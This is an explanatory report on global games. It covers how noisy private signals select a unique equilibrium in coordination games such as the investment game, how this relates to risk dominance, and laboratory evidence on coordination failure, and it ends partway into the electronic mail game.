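# Global games: how private signals select an equilibrium, and how the prediction has fared in experiments

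## Why do coordination games have several equilibria, and why does that matter?

In a coordination game, each player gains more from an action when others choose it too. Jean-Jacques Rousseau described an example in 1755. A group of hunters can bring down a stag only if they all take part, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Such games can have several equilibria, outcomes in which no player would want to switch actions if the others didn't. Everyone hunting the stag is one equilibrium, and everyone chasing hares is another.

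A global game is a coordination game in which players are slightly uncertain about the payoffs. The payoffs depend on a single number, the state, and each player receives a private, noisy signal of it. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) proved in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* that in games with two players and two actions, this noise can remove every equilibrium but one, even as it shrinks towards zero. Economists have since applied the idea to bank runs, currency crises and debt pricing, and experimenters have tested it on paid subjects. The problem it addresses, that a coordination game can have several equilibria, already arises in a very small game without noise.

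### The investment game

Two people decide at the same moment, without talking, whether to invest in a joint project. A player who stays out gets 0. A player who invests gets θ if the other invests too and θ − 1 if the other stays out. Here θ (theta) is the state, which one can think of as the project's quality. Morris and Shin (2000) open *Global Games*, their survey of the field, with this game, which they take from Carlsson and van Damme. The table gives the payoff to the player who chooses the row; the other player faces the same table.

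| | Other player invests | Other player does not invest |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | θ | θ − 1 |
| Do not invest | 0 | 0 |

Suppose both players know θ exactly. If θ is above 1, even a player who invests alone earns a positive payoff, θ − 1, so investing is dominant, meaning it is the best action whatever the other player does. If θ is below 0, investing loses money even when both players do it, so staying out is dominant.

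When θ is between 0 and 1, the best choice depends on what the other player does. If θ = 0.3, investing yields 0.3 when the partner invests and −0.7 when the partner stays out, while staying out always yields 0. A player therefore invests if they expect the partner to invest, and stays out otherwise. The partner's investment raises the payoff from investing by exactly 1, which turns a loss into a gain for any θ in this range.

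A list of strategies s, one for each player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player i can raise their payoff uᵢ(s) by changing only their own strategy, so each strategy is a best reply to the others. At θ = 0.3, "both invest" and "neither invests" are both Nash equilibria. An outcome in which only one player invests is not, since the lone investor would rather withdraw and the other would rather join.

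There is also a third equilibrium, in which the players randomise. If each invests with probability 1 − θ, here 0.7, the other is indifferent between the two actions. This equilibrium is fragile, because a slightly higher chance that one's partner invests makes investing strictly better, and a slightly lower chance makes it strictly worse. The two equilibria without randomising are more stable. Game theorists call them strict, meaning that a player who deviates alone ends up worse off.

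### What the players know about each other

A player at θ = 0.3 can know the payoffs exactly and still not know what to do, because they can't predict their partner's choice. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) uses the term strategic uncertainty for this doubt about how other players will respond to several equilibria, and stresses that it remains when information about the game is complete.

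To predict a partner's choice, a player has to think about what the partner believes. A player's belief about θ is a first-order belief, and a belief about the partner's first-order belief is a second-order belief. A third-order belief is about the partner's second-order belief, and so on without end. Beliefs of the second order and above are called higher-order beliefs.

Common knowledge is the special case in which every level of belief agrees. If an organiser reads out "θ is 0.3" with both players in the room, each player knows θ, knows that the other knows it, knows that the other knows that, and so on. If the organiser instead handed each player a sealed note with the same number, both would know θ, but neither would know what the other's note contained. The usual analysis of the investment game assumes the public announcement. Every level of belief then contains the same value of θ,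 which is compatible with both equilibria.

Morris and Shin trace the multiplicity of equilibria to two assumptions that theorists make to simplify the mathematics. The first is that payoffs are common knowledge, and the second is that each player is certain, in equilibrium, of what the others will do. Together, these assumptions allow beliefs and actions to match perfectly on either outcome. A player who was slightly unsure of the others could not take that match for granted.

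### What a theory with several equilibria leaves open

Having several equilibria undermines John Nash's original argument for Nash equilibrium. As van Damme (2002) explains in *Strategic Equilibrium*, the argument starts from the premise that "a rational prediction should be unique". If a theory of rational play recommends one strategy to each player, and the players know the theory, then the recommendations must form a Nash equilibrium, or some player would have reason to ignore them. The premise fails in the investment game at θ = 0.3, where "both invest" and "neither invests" would each hold up as recommendations if everyone expected them. If one player follows the first and the other follows the second, the investor gets −0.7 and the other misses a gain of 0.3. For this reason, Crawford argues that strategic uncertainty casts doubt even on whether it is rational to play an equilibrium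 strategy.

The theory also does not predict how behaviour changes with the payoffs. At θ = 0.9, a lone investor loses 0.1 and two investors gain 0.9 each. At θ = 0.1, a lone investor loses 0.9 and two investors gain 0.1 each. The two strict equilibria are the same in both cases, although most people would expect more investment at θ = 0.9.

Currency attacks show why having several equilibria matters in practice. Suppose a government fixes its exchange rate, a policy called a peg. Speculators can bet against the currency by selling it short, at a small cost. If enough of them sell, defending the peg becomes too expensive, the government lets the currency fall, and those who sold make a profit. If few sell, the peg holds and the sellers lose the cost of the trade. In *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks* (Morris and Shin, 1998), the economy can be so weak that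 the peg falls without any attack, or so strong that an attack cannot be profitable. Between these extremes, the currency is "ripe for attack". If speculators expect an attack, they sell and bring it about, and if they expect none, they hold back and the peg survives.

Self-fulfilling beliefs explain why attacks sometimes come without any visible change in the economy, but they don't explain the timing. Morris and Shin note that, by most accounts, the European Exchange Rate Mechanism was vulnerable to attack for at least two years before its crisis in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before its own. Throughout those periods, both an attack and no attack would have been equilibria. To explain the timing, an economist has to add something from outside the model that shifted everyone's expectations at once. Economists call such a trigger a sunspot if it doesn't affect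 the payoffs.

Multiple equilibria also make it hard to advise a government. Some economists have proposed making currency trades more expensive to discourage attacks. A higher cost can move the edge of the ripe range, so that the currency becomes safe in a few states of the economy. Where the currency is still ripe, however, attack and calm both remain equilibria, and the model doesn't give a probability of attack, so it can't show whether the policy makes one less likely. Morris and Shin reply that noisy private signals leave a single threshold for the attack, and that its position depends on the cost of trading.

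Even when a theory predicts a single outcome, that outcome can be bad for all the players. Morris and Shin separate the question of whether players can end up with such an outcome from the question of whether the theory allows more than one. Bank runs, for example, could be both inefficient and fully predictable.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Game theorists long tried to discard unwanted equilibria by adding requirements to Nash's definition. These requirements do not help in coordination games, because strict equilibria survive all the established tests. In their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten instead compared equilibria with each other. The rest of this report relies on two of their criteria.

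An equilibrium is payoff-dominant, or efficient, if it gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. At θ = 0.3, each player gets 0.3 if both invest and 0 if both stay out, so "both invest" is payoff-dominant, as it is for every θ between 0 and 1.

Risk dominance concerns how much confidence in the partner each equilibrium requires. In a symmetric game with two players and two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best against a partner equally likely to choose either action. At θ = 0.3 investing against such a partner yields on average

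½ × 0.3 + ½ × (−0.7) = −0.2,

which is worse than the 0 from staying out. "Neither invests" is therefore risk-dominant. In general the average is θ − ½, so risk dominance switches to investing at θ = ½. Above that value the two criteria agree, and between 0 and ½ they conflict.

For two-by-two games that need not be symmetric, the rule compares what the players lose by deviating. Let the two strict equilibria be A and B. Write Lᵢ(A) for the amount that player i loses by leaving A alone, and Lᵢ(B) for the loss from leaving B alone. Then A risk-dominates B if

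L₁(A) × L₂(A) > L₁(B) × L₂(B).

In the investment game, a player who alone switches away from "both invest" loses θ, and one who alone switches away from "neither invests" loses 1 − θ. At θ = 0.3, the products of the two players' losses are 0.09 and 0.49, so staying out is again risk-dominant.

The product reflects how confident each player must be that the other will choose the same action. Player i is willing to play A if the probability that the partner does so is at least Lᵢ(B) / (Lᵢ(A) + Lᵢ(B)). An equilibrium is risk-dominant if the two players' required probabilities add up to less than 1 (Yildiz, *Global Games*, lecture slides). At θ = 0.3, investing requires 0.7 from each player, or 1.4 in all, while staying out requires 0.3 from each, or 0.6 in all, so staying out is risk-dominant. The condition also applies when the players' losses differ. Suppose player 1 loses 6 by leaving A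 and 1 by leaving B, while player 2 loses 2 and 3. If each thought the other equally likely to play A or B, player 1 would choose A and player 2 would choose B. The products are 12 for A and 3 for B, so A is risk-dominant. Player 1 requires a probability of only 1/7 to play A and player 2 requires 3/5, which add up to less than 1.

When the criteria conflict, Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first. One argument for doing so, which goes back to Thomas Schelling's idea of tacit bargaining, is that the players know they would agree on the better equilibrium if they could talk, so they can reach it without talking. Van Damme and Carlsson (1993), in *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games*, object that this comes close to assuming that the players reason as a group, when the task was to explain what each would do alone. As a test of intuition, they offer a bet in which you win $10,000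 if a stranger accepts a similar bet and lose $90,000 if the stranger declines. This is the investment game at θ = 0.1 with the stakes multiplied by 100,000. The efficient equilibrium is for both players to accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90 percent sure that the other will accept, and van Damme and Carlsson think that many people would hesitate even after a conversation.

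Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance criterion assumes that each player considers the partner's two actions equally likely, although nothing in the rules of the game implies this. Van Damme and Carlsson regard the assumption as somewhat ad hoc, and they see the merit of global games in deriving the players' uncertainty from the way they receive information.

### The coordination experiments of about 1990

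Around 1990 two groups of economists ran laboratory experiments on coordination games with subjects who knew the payoffs exactly. Their results are the standard evidence that people can miss the efficient equilibrium. In experiments first reported in *Selection Criteria in Coordination Games* (Ross, Cooper and colleagues, 1987), experienced subjects settled on a Nash equilibrium, but not always on the efficient one. Changing the payoffs of a dominated strategy, one that no player should ever use, could change which equilibrium they reached. Ross and colleagues suggest that players at first allowed for the chance that their partner would use it anyway.

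The clearest example is a stag hunt from Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*. A safe action paid 800 whatever the partner did, while a risky action paid 1,000 if the partner also chose it and nothing otherwise. Subtracting 800 from every payoff and dividing by 1,000 gives the investment game at θ = 0.2, where taking the risk is efficient and playing safe is risk-dominant. Ellingsen and Östling report in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* that 0 percent of pairs reached the efficient equilibrium without communication, 53 percent did when one player could first announce an intention, and 91 percent did when both could.

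These figures seem to support Schelling's argument, at least for players who can talk, but later work makes that support look fragile. Kenneth Clark, Stephen Kay and Martin Sefton ran the game again and found that 2 percent of pairs reached the efficient equilibrium without messages and 70 percent with two-way messages. They then changed the safe action so that it paid more when the partner took the risk. This gave even a player who meant to play safe a reason to promise to take the risk, and only 19 percent of pairs reached the efficient equilibrium with two-way messages.

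In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990), groups of 14 to 16 subjects played a game in which each chose an effort from 1 to 7. A subject earned $0.60, plus $0.20 times the lowest effort in the group, minus $0.10 times their own effort. Each earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. Every outcome in which all subjects chose the same effort was a strict equilibrium. A subject who chose 7 earned $0.10 if even one other person chose 1.

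Choices were widely spread at first and then fell quickly. According to Crawford, 72 percent of subjects had reached the lowest effort within ten rounds. When the experimenters made effort free, so that high effort carried no risk, 96 percent chose 7 by the fifth round, which shows that the subjects had not misunderstood the game. When the cost returned, 84 percent were at the lowest effort within five rounds.

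Group size explains much of the collapse. If players choose only between efforts 7 and 1, choosing 7 earns $0.60 more than choosing 1 when everyone else chooses 7, and $0.60 less when anyone else chooses 1. With fifteen others, each independently 95 percent likely to choose 7, the chance that all of them do is about 46 percent, so effort 1 is the better bet. With a single partner who is 95 percent likely to choose 7, effort 7 is clearly better. When the same two people stayed together, 90 percent of subjects reached the highest effort within seven rounds, though this may also be because players can teach a fixed partner by example. When partners changed every round, efforts changed without a clear trend.

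Other laboratories reproduced the decline in large groups, but how far it generalises is less certain. Devetag and Ortmann (2006), in *When and Why?*, point out that "coordination failure" can mean missing every equilibrium or settling on an inefficient one, and the early experiments became famous for the second. Their survey lists many changes that help people reach the efficient outcome, including smaller groups, lower effort costs, fixed partners, more rounds and the chance to talk. They conclude that failure is probably the exception outside the laboratory, where these conditions are common. But they concede that a survey of experiments cannot settle how common failure is, because few researchers had matched their designs to measurements of real situations.

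## How do noisy private signals leave only one equilibrium?

When both players of the investment game know θ, the game has two strict equilibria for every θ between 0 and 1. In Van Damme and Carlsson's version, each player instead sees θ with a small error and doesn't see what the other saw. Each still knows θ almost exactly, but can no longer be sure what the other knows. That uncertainty is enough to rule out every strategy except investing when one's signal is above ½ and staying out when it is below.

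### The investment game with signals

Morris and Shin present the argument with normally distributed errors, which keep the arithmetic short. Player i sees the signal

xᵢ = θ + εᵢ,

where the error εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ (sigma), independently of θ and of the other player's error. The players then choose at the same moment, without comparing signals. The payoffs are as before. It is common knowledge how the signals arise and how large σ is. Only θ itself is not common knowledge.

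A player's belief about θ after seeing a signal also depends on their prior, the belief they held beforehand. Morris and Shin assume a flat prior, under which every value of θ on the real number line is equally likely. This is not a true probability distribution, because the total probability would be infinite, but the beliefs players form after seeing a signal are still well defined. The flat prior approximates any prior that varies little over the width of the errors.

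Under these assumptions, a player with signal x thinks θ is normally distributed around x with standard deviation σ. The partner's signal is θ plus a second error with the same standard deviation, so the player thinks the partner's signal is normally distributed around x with standard deviation √2σ, or about 1.41σ. If σ is 0.1 and the player sees 0.7, they expect θ to be 0.7 and are 95 percent sure that the partner's signal lies between 0.42 and 0.98.

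### Elimination from the edges

The argument uses iterated elimination, which removes strategies in rounds. The first round removes every strategy that uses a dominated action at some signal. Other actions then become dominated, so the next round removes the strategies that use them, and so on.

In the first round, a player whose signal is above 1 must invest, because they expect θ to be in the range where investing is dominant. A player whose signal is below 0 must stay out, because they expect θ to be in the range where staying out is dominant. These two ranges are the dominance regions. The first round does not determine what players with signals between 0 and 1 do.

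In the second round, a player who sees 0.9 when σ = 0.1 knows that a rational partner invests at any signal above 1. The first round doesn't determine what the partner does at lower signals, but at worst the partner stays out at all of them. The partner's signal is below 1 with probability Φ(0.1/0.141), or 0.76, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Investing therefore yields at least 0.9 − 0.76 = 0.14 on average, more than the 0 from staying out. The player invests, even though 0.9 is outside the dominance region.

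A player who sees 0.8 cannot yet reason this way. The chance that the partner's signal is below 1 is 0.92, so the worst-case payoff from investing is 0.8 − 0.92 = −0.12. The break-even signal in this round is about 0.852, and everyone with a higher signal invests. In the third round, the player who sees 0.8 knows that a partner with a signal above 0.852 will invest. The chance that the partner's signal is below 0.852 is only 0.64, so investing yields at least 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16.

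The same reasoning applies upwards from 0. A player with a slightly positive signal would gain by investing only if the partner almost certainly invested too, but the partner may well have a signal below 0 and stay out, so this player stays out too. Each round widens the range of high signals at which players must invest and the range of low signals at which they must not.

We need to check only the worst case, because the partner's investment always raises a player's payoff from investing. The worst case is the remaining strategy in which the partner invests least, which is to invest only when the partner's signal is above the current bound. If investing is better than not investing against that strategy, it is also better against all the others.

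Van Damme and Carlsson retell the argument with Rousseau's hunters. Each hunter estimates how many hares are in the forest. One who sees very many hares gives up on the stag. One who sees somewhat fewer would stay if the others stayed, but suspects that another hunter has seen more and will leave. Hunters who see even fewer hares also doubt that the others will stay, because another hunter may suspect that someone will leave. Van Damme and Carlsson call this a "remote influence" of the dominance regions on states far from them.

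### The best-reply cutoff

A threshold strategy with cutoff k means investing exactly when the signal is above k. Against a partner who uses it, a player with signal x expects to earn, by investing,

x − Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

The first term is the expected value of θ. The second is the probability that the partner's signal is below k, in which case the partner stays out and the investor loses 1. The expression rises with x for two reasons: a higher signal points to a better project, and it also makes it likelier that the partner's signal is above k. There is therefore exactly one signal at which the player is indifferent. Morris and Shin call it b(k), the value of x that solves

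x = Φ((k − x)/(√2σ)).

The best reply to a threshold strategy with cutoff k is a threshold strategy with cutoff b(k). If k rises, the partner invests less often and the player needs a higher signal before investing, so b is increasing in k.

After the first round of elimination, players must invest above 1 and must stay out below 0. Each later round applies b once to both bounds, giving b(1) and b(0), then b(b(1)) and b(b(0)), and so on. The upper bound keeps falling and the lower bound keeps rising, but they never cross because b is increasing.

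The bounds can stop only at a value that b leaves unchanged. If b(k) = k, then putting x = k into the equation gives

k = Φ(0) = ½.

There is only one such value, so both bounds converge to ½. The table shows the bounds after each round. The lower bound is always 1 minus the upper bound, because the game is symmetric around ½.

| Round | Lower bound, σ = 0.1 | Upper bound, σ = 0.1 | Upper bound, σ = 0.01 |
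|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.148 | 0.852 | 0.973 |
| 3 | 0.245 | 0.755 | 0.950 |
| 4 | 0.314 | 0.686 | 0.929 |
| 5 | 0.363 | 0.637 | 0.910 |
| 6 | 0.399 | 0.601 | 0.892 |
| 14 | 0.491 | 0.509 | 0.78 |

With σ = 0.1, the upper bound comes within 0.01 of ½ thirteen rounds after the first. With σ = 0.01, it takes about 108. Less noise means more rounds, which may seem odd for a result about what happens as noise disappears. The reason becomes visible when the equation for b(k) is solved for k, which gives the distance that the bound moves in one round:

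k − b(k) = √2σ × Φ⁻¹(b(k)).

Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The step is proportional to σ. For example, the step that brings the bound to 0.75 is about 0.095 if σ = 0.1 and about 0.0095 if σ = 0.01. Only players whose signals are within a few standard deviations of the current bound are reassured by what the partner would do above it. A player whose signal is much further below the bound is almost sure that the partner's signal is below it too. When σ is small, the number of rounds needed is roughly 1/σ, so σ = 0.001 would take more than a thousand rounds.

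The steps also shrink as the bound approaches ½, because Φ⁻¹(½) is 0. The bound therefore moves slowly near ½ even when σ = 0.1.

Each round after the first requires players to know more about each other's rationality. In the second round, each player must know that the partner is rational. In the third, each must know that the partner knows this, and so on. Players must therefore be able to rely on very long chains of such knowledge, though they don't have to predict each other's strategies correctly from the start, as Nash equilibrium requires. Later experiments examined whether real people do rely on such chains. Morris and Shin point out that a player can also reach the right choice without any chain, by acting as if the partner were equally likely to invest or not.

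### Why the player at the cutoff is evenly split

The value ½ comes from the belief of a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff. The partner invests if their signal is higher. Both signals contain the same θ, so the partner's signal is higher exactly when the partner's error is higher. Under a flat prior, the player learns nothing about their own error from their signal. Both errors come from the same distribution, so each is equally likely to be the higher one. The player therefore assigns probability ½ to the partner investing.

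Investing then yields θ with probability ½ and θ − 1 with probability ½, or x − ½ on average. A player at the cutoff must be indifferent, so x = ½. The same calculation defines risk dominance in a symmetric game, except that here the even split follows from how the players get their information. The split does not depend on σ or on the normal distribution.

Only a player whose signal is exactly at the cutoff thinks the partner is equally likely to invest or not. Suppose σ = 0.01 and both players use the cutoff ½. A player who sees 0.55 is more than 99.9 percent sure that the partner will invest, and a player who sees 0.45 is equally sure that the partner will not. As the noise shrinks, strategic uncertainty is confined to a narrower band of signals around ½, but what happens in that band still determines how everyone outside it behaves.

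When the noise is small, the two players nearly always make the same choice unless θ is close to ½. Given θ, each player invests with probability Φ((θ − ½)/σ), independently of the other. At θ = 0.6 and σ = 0.1, this probability is 84 percent, and the players make different choices 27 percent of the time. If σ falls to 0.01 at the same θ, they almost never choose differently. At θ = ½, they make different choices half the time, however small σ is.

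The predictable outcome is inefficient at low values of θ. When the noise is small, both players stay out for all θ between 0 and ½, although both would gain if both invested. The global-game selection is the equilibrium that survives as the noise shrinks to zero. In this game, it is "neither invests" when θ is below ½ and "both invest" when θ is above ½.

Players who could tell each other their signals might avoid this loss. Morris and Shin, drawing on work by Sandeep Baliga and Morris, add a small payoff δ (delta) that a player receives whenever the partner invests, whatever the player does. This doesn't change anyone's best action, so the cutoff without communication remains ½. If δ is zero or negative, there is an equilibrium in which both players report their signals truthfully and then invest whenever doing so is efficient. If δ is positive, a player who plans to stay out still wants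 the partner to invest and has a reason to exaggerate, so fully truthful reporting cannot be an equilibrium. Clark, Kay and Sefton's subjects had the same incentive to mislead when a change in the payoffs made their promises less effective.

### Players with different stakes

When the players' payoffs differ, a player whose signal is at the cutoff need not give probability ½ to the partner investing. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cutoffs above which players 1 and 2 invest. Under a flat prior, the probability that player 1, at signal c₁, gives to player 2's signal being above c₂ and the probability that player 2, at signal c₂, gives to player 1's signal being above c₁ add up to 1. Daisuke Oyama's lecture slides *Global Games* (2024) contain a short proof. If c₁ is a little higher than c₂, player 1 at the cutoff gives a probability above ½ to player 2 investing, and player 2 at the cutoff gives a probability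 below ½, by the same amount, to player 1 investing.

Each player must also be indifferent at their cutoff, so their confidence that the partner will invest equals the minimum they need in order to invest themselves. The two required probabilities therefore add up to 1. As the noise shrinks, the cutoffs move together, because a player whose cutoff was far above the partner's would be certain at that cutoff that the partner invests, and would want to invest at lower signals too. In the limit, both cutoffs lie at the state where the required probabilities add up to 1, which is where risk dominance switches from one equilibrium to the other.

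Suppose, for example, that investing alone pays player 2 θ − ½ instead of θ − 1. Player 1 still invests only if the probability that the partner invests is at least 1 − θ, but player 2 requires only 1 − 2θ. These two probabilities add up to 1 at θ = ⅓, where player 1 requires ⅔ and player 2 requires ⅓. With small noise, both players invest above θ = ⅓ and stay out below it, so lowering one player's risk makes both more willing to invest.

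### The theorem for two players and two actions

Van Damme and Carlsson proved the result for a much larger class of games than the investment game. Yildiz (2022), in *Graduate Game Theory*, gives a version in which θ can be a list of several numbers, so that many payoffs can be uncertain at once. It makes these assumptions:

- There are two players with two actions each, and the payoffs change smoothly with θ, at a limited rate.
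- Both players start from the same prior, which has a smooth, bounded density that is positive at every possible θ.
- Each player sees θ plus σ times an error. The errors are bounded, independent of θ, and have a continuous joint density.

Take a state θ and one of the equilibria, say the one in which both players choose A. Suppose a continuous path of states leads from θ to a state where A is dominant for both players, and "both choose A" is risk-dominant or dominant at every point along the path. Then, if σ is small enough, A is the only action that survives iterated elimination for a player whose signal is θ. How small σ must be can depend on θ.

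In the investment game, the path is a segment of the number line. A path from θ = 0.75 can run up past 1, where investing is dominant, without going below ½. A path from θ = 0.3 can run down past 0 without going above ½. Only θ = ½ has no such path.

Yildiz also applies the theorem to a contest in which each player wants to do the opposite of what the other does. In its simplest version, a player who gives way gets 0, a lone claimant i gets θᵢ, and if both claim they get θ₁ − 1 and θ₂ − 1. When θ₁ and θ₂ both lie between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria without randomising, and in each of them one player claims and the other gives way. Neither is payoff-dominant, since each player prefers the one in which they claim. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which the player with the larger θᵢ claims. Suppose θ₁ = 0.8 and θ₂ = 0.6. There is a path from this point along which θ₁ rises above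 1 and θ₂ falls below 0, with θ₁ larger throughout. At the end of the path, claiming is dominant for player 1 and giving way is dominant for player 2, so small noise selects that outcome at the start of the path too.

Without such a path, risk dominance is not enough. Suppose that the project's quality rises with θ to a peak of 0.7 and then falls below zero. Investing is risk-dominant near the peak, but no state makes it dominant. Staying out at every signal is an equilibrium, since a lone investor would lose money in every state. The elimination that starts at low quality also stops before the peak, at the point where staying out is no longer risk-dominant.

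### What the dominance regions contribute

Iterated elimination starts from the dominance regions and cannot start without them. Suppose it is common knowledge that θ lies between 0.1 and 0.9. Investing at every signal is then an equilibrium, because a player who expects the partner to invest expects to gain at least 0.1. Never investing is also an equilibrium, because a lone investor loses at least 0.1. No action is dominated at any signal, even though the signals are as noisy as before.

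Noise limits the possible equilibria even when a game has no dominance regions. Chassang (2007), in *Essays on Coordination, Cooperation, and Learning*, studied two-by-two games of this kind that have a risk-dominance border, and proved that with small noise exactly three equilibria remain: always choosing one action, always choosing the other, and a threshold strategy whose cutoff approaches the risk-dominance border. He argues that noise makes it hard to switch between actions, because a player at the switching point must be indifferent. When a game also has dominance regions, they guarantee that players switch somewhere.

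If only one side has a dominance region, the argument determines what players do only on that side of ½. If θ ranges from 0.1 to well above 1, for example, the upper bound starts at 1 and falls to ½ as before, so players must invest above ½. Always investing is still an equilibrium, so the efficient outcome is possible at every state, but it is not guaranteed below ½.

The result holds even if the regions are very unlikely, as long as a fixed prior gives them positive probability and σ is small enough. Morris and Shin call this a "grain of doubt" with large consequences, and note that van Damme linked it to Schelling's analysis of surprise attacks, in which each side fears that the other might strike first. The dependence on these regions is a weak point in applications. To predict what investors do at θ = 0.6, a modeller has to believe that some project is worth investing in alone, and that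 the players take this possibility seriously, even if nobody has ever seen such a project.

### What the prior and the errors contribute

The argument does not need a flat prior if the noise is small relative to the variation in the prior. When the errors are tiny, a signal leaves only a narrow range of states possible, and a smooth prior is almost flat across that range. Yildiz's formula for a normal prior shows how quickly the prior's influence fades. If both players initially expect θ to be 0, with a standard deviation of 1, they invest once their estimate of θ exceeds 0.515 when σ = 0.1, and 0.501 when σ = 0.01. Their initial pessimism therefore barely raises the cutoff above its level under a flat prior.

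If the prior is much narrower, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and σ stays at 0.01, the cutoff moves to 0.69. The signals are still ten times as precise as the prior, but a player who sees 0.6 is very surprised and suspects that the partner's signal was a little worse. In Yildiz's formula, the cutoff depends on roughly σ divided by the variance of the prior. If both shrink together so that this ratio stays fixed, the cutoff does not approach ½, and at high enough ratios several equilibria can return. This does not happen in the theorem because the prior stays fixed while σ goes to zero.

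The prediction also depends on the players sharing the same prior. Yildiz considers the case where each player thinks, at every signal, that the partner's signal is higher with probability q. A player at the cutoff then expects to earn x − (1 − q) by investing, so the cutoff is 1 − q, which can be anywhere between 0 and 1. If each is 90 percent sure that the other's signal is higher, both invest at any signal above 0.1. These beliefs can't both be right on average, but each player can hold them consistently.

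A unique equilibrium requires the errors to be spread out smoothly. In another of Yildiz's exercises, each error is −σ, 0 or σ with equal probability, so the two signals coincide one time in three. A player whose signal is at the cutoff gives probability ⅓ to the partner's signal being below it, while a player just under the cutoff gives this probability ⅔. With the exercise's payoffs, every cutoff between ⅓ and ⅔ is then an equilibrium, however small σ is. If the errors were always identical, the players would see the same signal and know it, and all the original equilibria would return. The theorem allows errors to be correlated, as long as the correlation is not perfect.

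At the other extreme, more than one equilibrium can remain if the players' information has nothing in common. Van Damme and Carlsson show this with a different kind of uncertainty about the stag hunt. Two hunters each get 1 from the stag if both stay. For each hunter, independently, there is a 1 percent chance that a hare runs past and makes leaving worth more than 1. Otherwise, leaving is worth 0.7. Staying whenever there is no hare is an equilibrium, because the partner also stays 99 percent of the time and 0.99 is more than 0.7. Always leaving is also an equilibrium.

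A hunter who sees no hare in this example is always 99 percent sure that the other has seen none, so the doubt does not spread. In the global game, a player just outside a dominance region thinks the partner is almost as likely to be inside it as not, which starts the elimination. John Harsanyi had shown in 1973 that small independent shocks to payoffs can justify almost any equilibrium of a game. Van Damme and Carlsson conclude that the appropriate kind of uncertainty depends on the situation. The global game is the better model if a project's prospects are much the same for everyone and people differ only in how they read them.

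### Small noise and no noise

When σ = 0, both players see θ itself, so each value of θ is a separate game with common knowledge of the payoffs. For every θ between 0 and 1, they can coordinate on either action. The equilibria therefore include investing whenever θ is above 0, investing only when it is above 1, and investing only when it is between 0.2 and 0.3 or above 0.7. But for any σ above 0, however small, the only equilibrium under a flat prior is for each player to invest when their signal is above ½.

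The bound moves by √2σ × Φ⁻¹(b(k)) in each round. If σ is one in a million, the steps are tiny, but about a million of them still bring the bound close to ½, whereas if σ is exactly 0, the bound stays at 1. The limit is therefore ½ if the number of rounds goes to infinity before the noise shrinks to zero, but setting the noise to zero first selects no equilibrium.

Yildiz describes the relation between the noisy and noise-free games as continuous in one direction only. As σ goes to zero, the equilibrium of the noisy game approaches an equilibrium of the noise-free game, but most equilibria of the noise-free game are not near any equilibrium of a game with a little noise. For example, "both invest" at θ = 0.3 is stable by every standard test when the payoffs are common knowledge, but it is no longer an equilibrium when each player observes θ with an independent error in the sixth decimal place.

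## Why does a small loss of common knowledge change so much?

A player whose signal is off only in the sixth decimal place is almost certain of θ and of what the partner believes about θ. But the uncertainty grows slightly with each further level of belief, and after enough levels it includes states where one of the actions is dominant. Theorists have used this to explain why tiny noise matters, and to show that a different kind of small uncertainty could select the other equilibrium.

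### What players know about each other's knowledge

Suppose each signal is within ε (epsilon) of θ, and both players know this. A player with signal x knows that θ is within ε of x. The partner's signal is also within ε of θ, so it is within 2ε of x. The partner knows only that θ is within ε of that signal, so the player can be sure only that the partner places θ within 3ε of x. Each further level of belief involves one more signal, which widens the range by 2ε on each side. At level n, the range is x ± (2n − 1)ε. The table shows the first four levels for x = 0.3 and ε = 0.05.

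| Level | What the player with signal 0.3 knows |
|---|---|
| 1 | θ is between 0.25 and 0.35 |
| 2 | The partner knows that θ is between 0.15 and 0.45 |
| 3 | The partner knows that the player knows that θ is between 0.05 and 0.55 |
| 4 | The partner knows that the player knows that the partner knows that θ is between −0.05 and 0.65 |

The first three levels rule out states below 0, where staying out is dominant, but the fourth doesn't. The player at 0.3 can imagine a partner at 0.2, who can imagine a player at 0.1, who can imagine a partner at 0, who thinks θ may be slightly negative. Yet both players are sure that θ is positive. With smaller errors, the chain still reaches a negative θ but takes more steps. If ε is one millionth, it first does so at level 150,001.

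When θ = 0.3 is common knowledge, the players have no reason at any level of belief to doubt that both will invest, but with noisy signals they always have one at some level. That reason for doubt doesn't determine what they choose by itself, because at level 8 a player whose signal is 0.3 also can't rule out states above 1, where investing is dominant.

A player can stay out even when her signal is closer to the region where investing is dominant. Suppose investing pays θ³ or θ³ − 1 instead of θ or θ − 1. The dominance regions still begin at 0 and 1, but the risk-dominant action now switches from staying out to investing at about θ = 0.79, where θ³ = ½. A player who sees 0.7 therefore stays out if the noise is small, although 0.7 is much closer to 1 than to 0. The outcome depends on how likely each step in the chain is, as well as on whether it is possible. In the original game, if all errors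 between −0.05 and 0.05 are equally likely and the prior is flat, iterated elimination takes nine rounds to show that a player who sees 0.3 must stay out.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, described a similar effect four years before van Damme and Carlsson published their theorem. Two players face one of two coordination games, and only one of the players learns which. Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, retell the example with the payoffs of the investment game:

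1. The state θ is either −0.4 or 0.4, with equal probability, and only player 1 sees it. Staying out is dominant at −0.4. At 0.4, the game would have two strict equilibria if θ were common knowledge.
2. If θ is 0.4, player 1's computer sends a message to player 2's computer. Each computer automatically answers every message it receives.
3. Each message has a 50 percent chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops at the first loss.
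4. Each player sees how many messages their own computer sent and received. Both then choose at the same moment.

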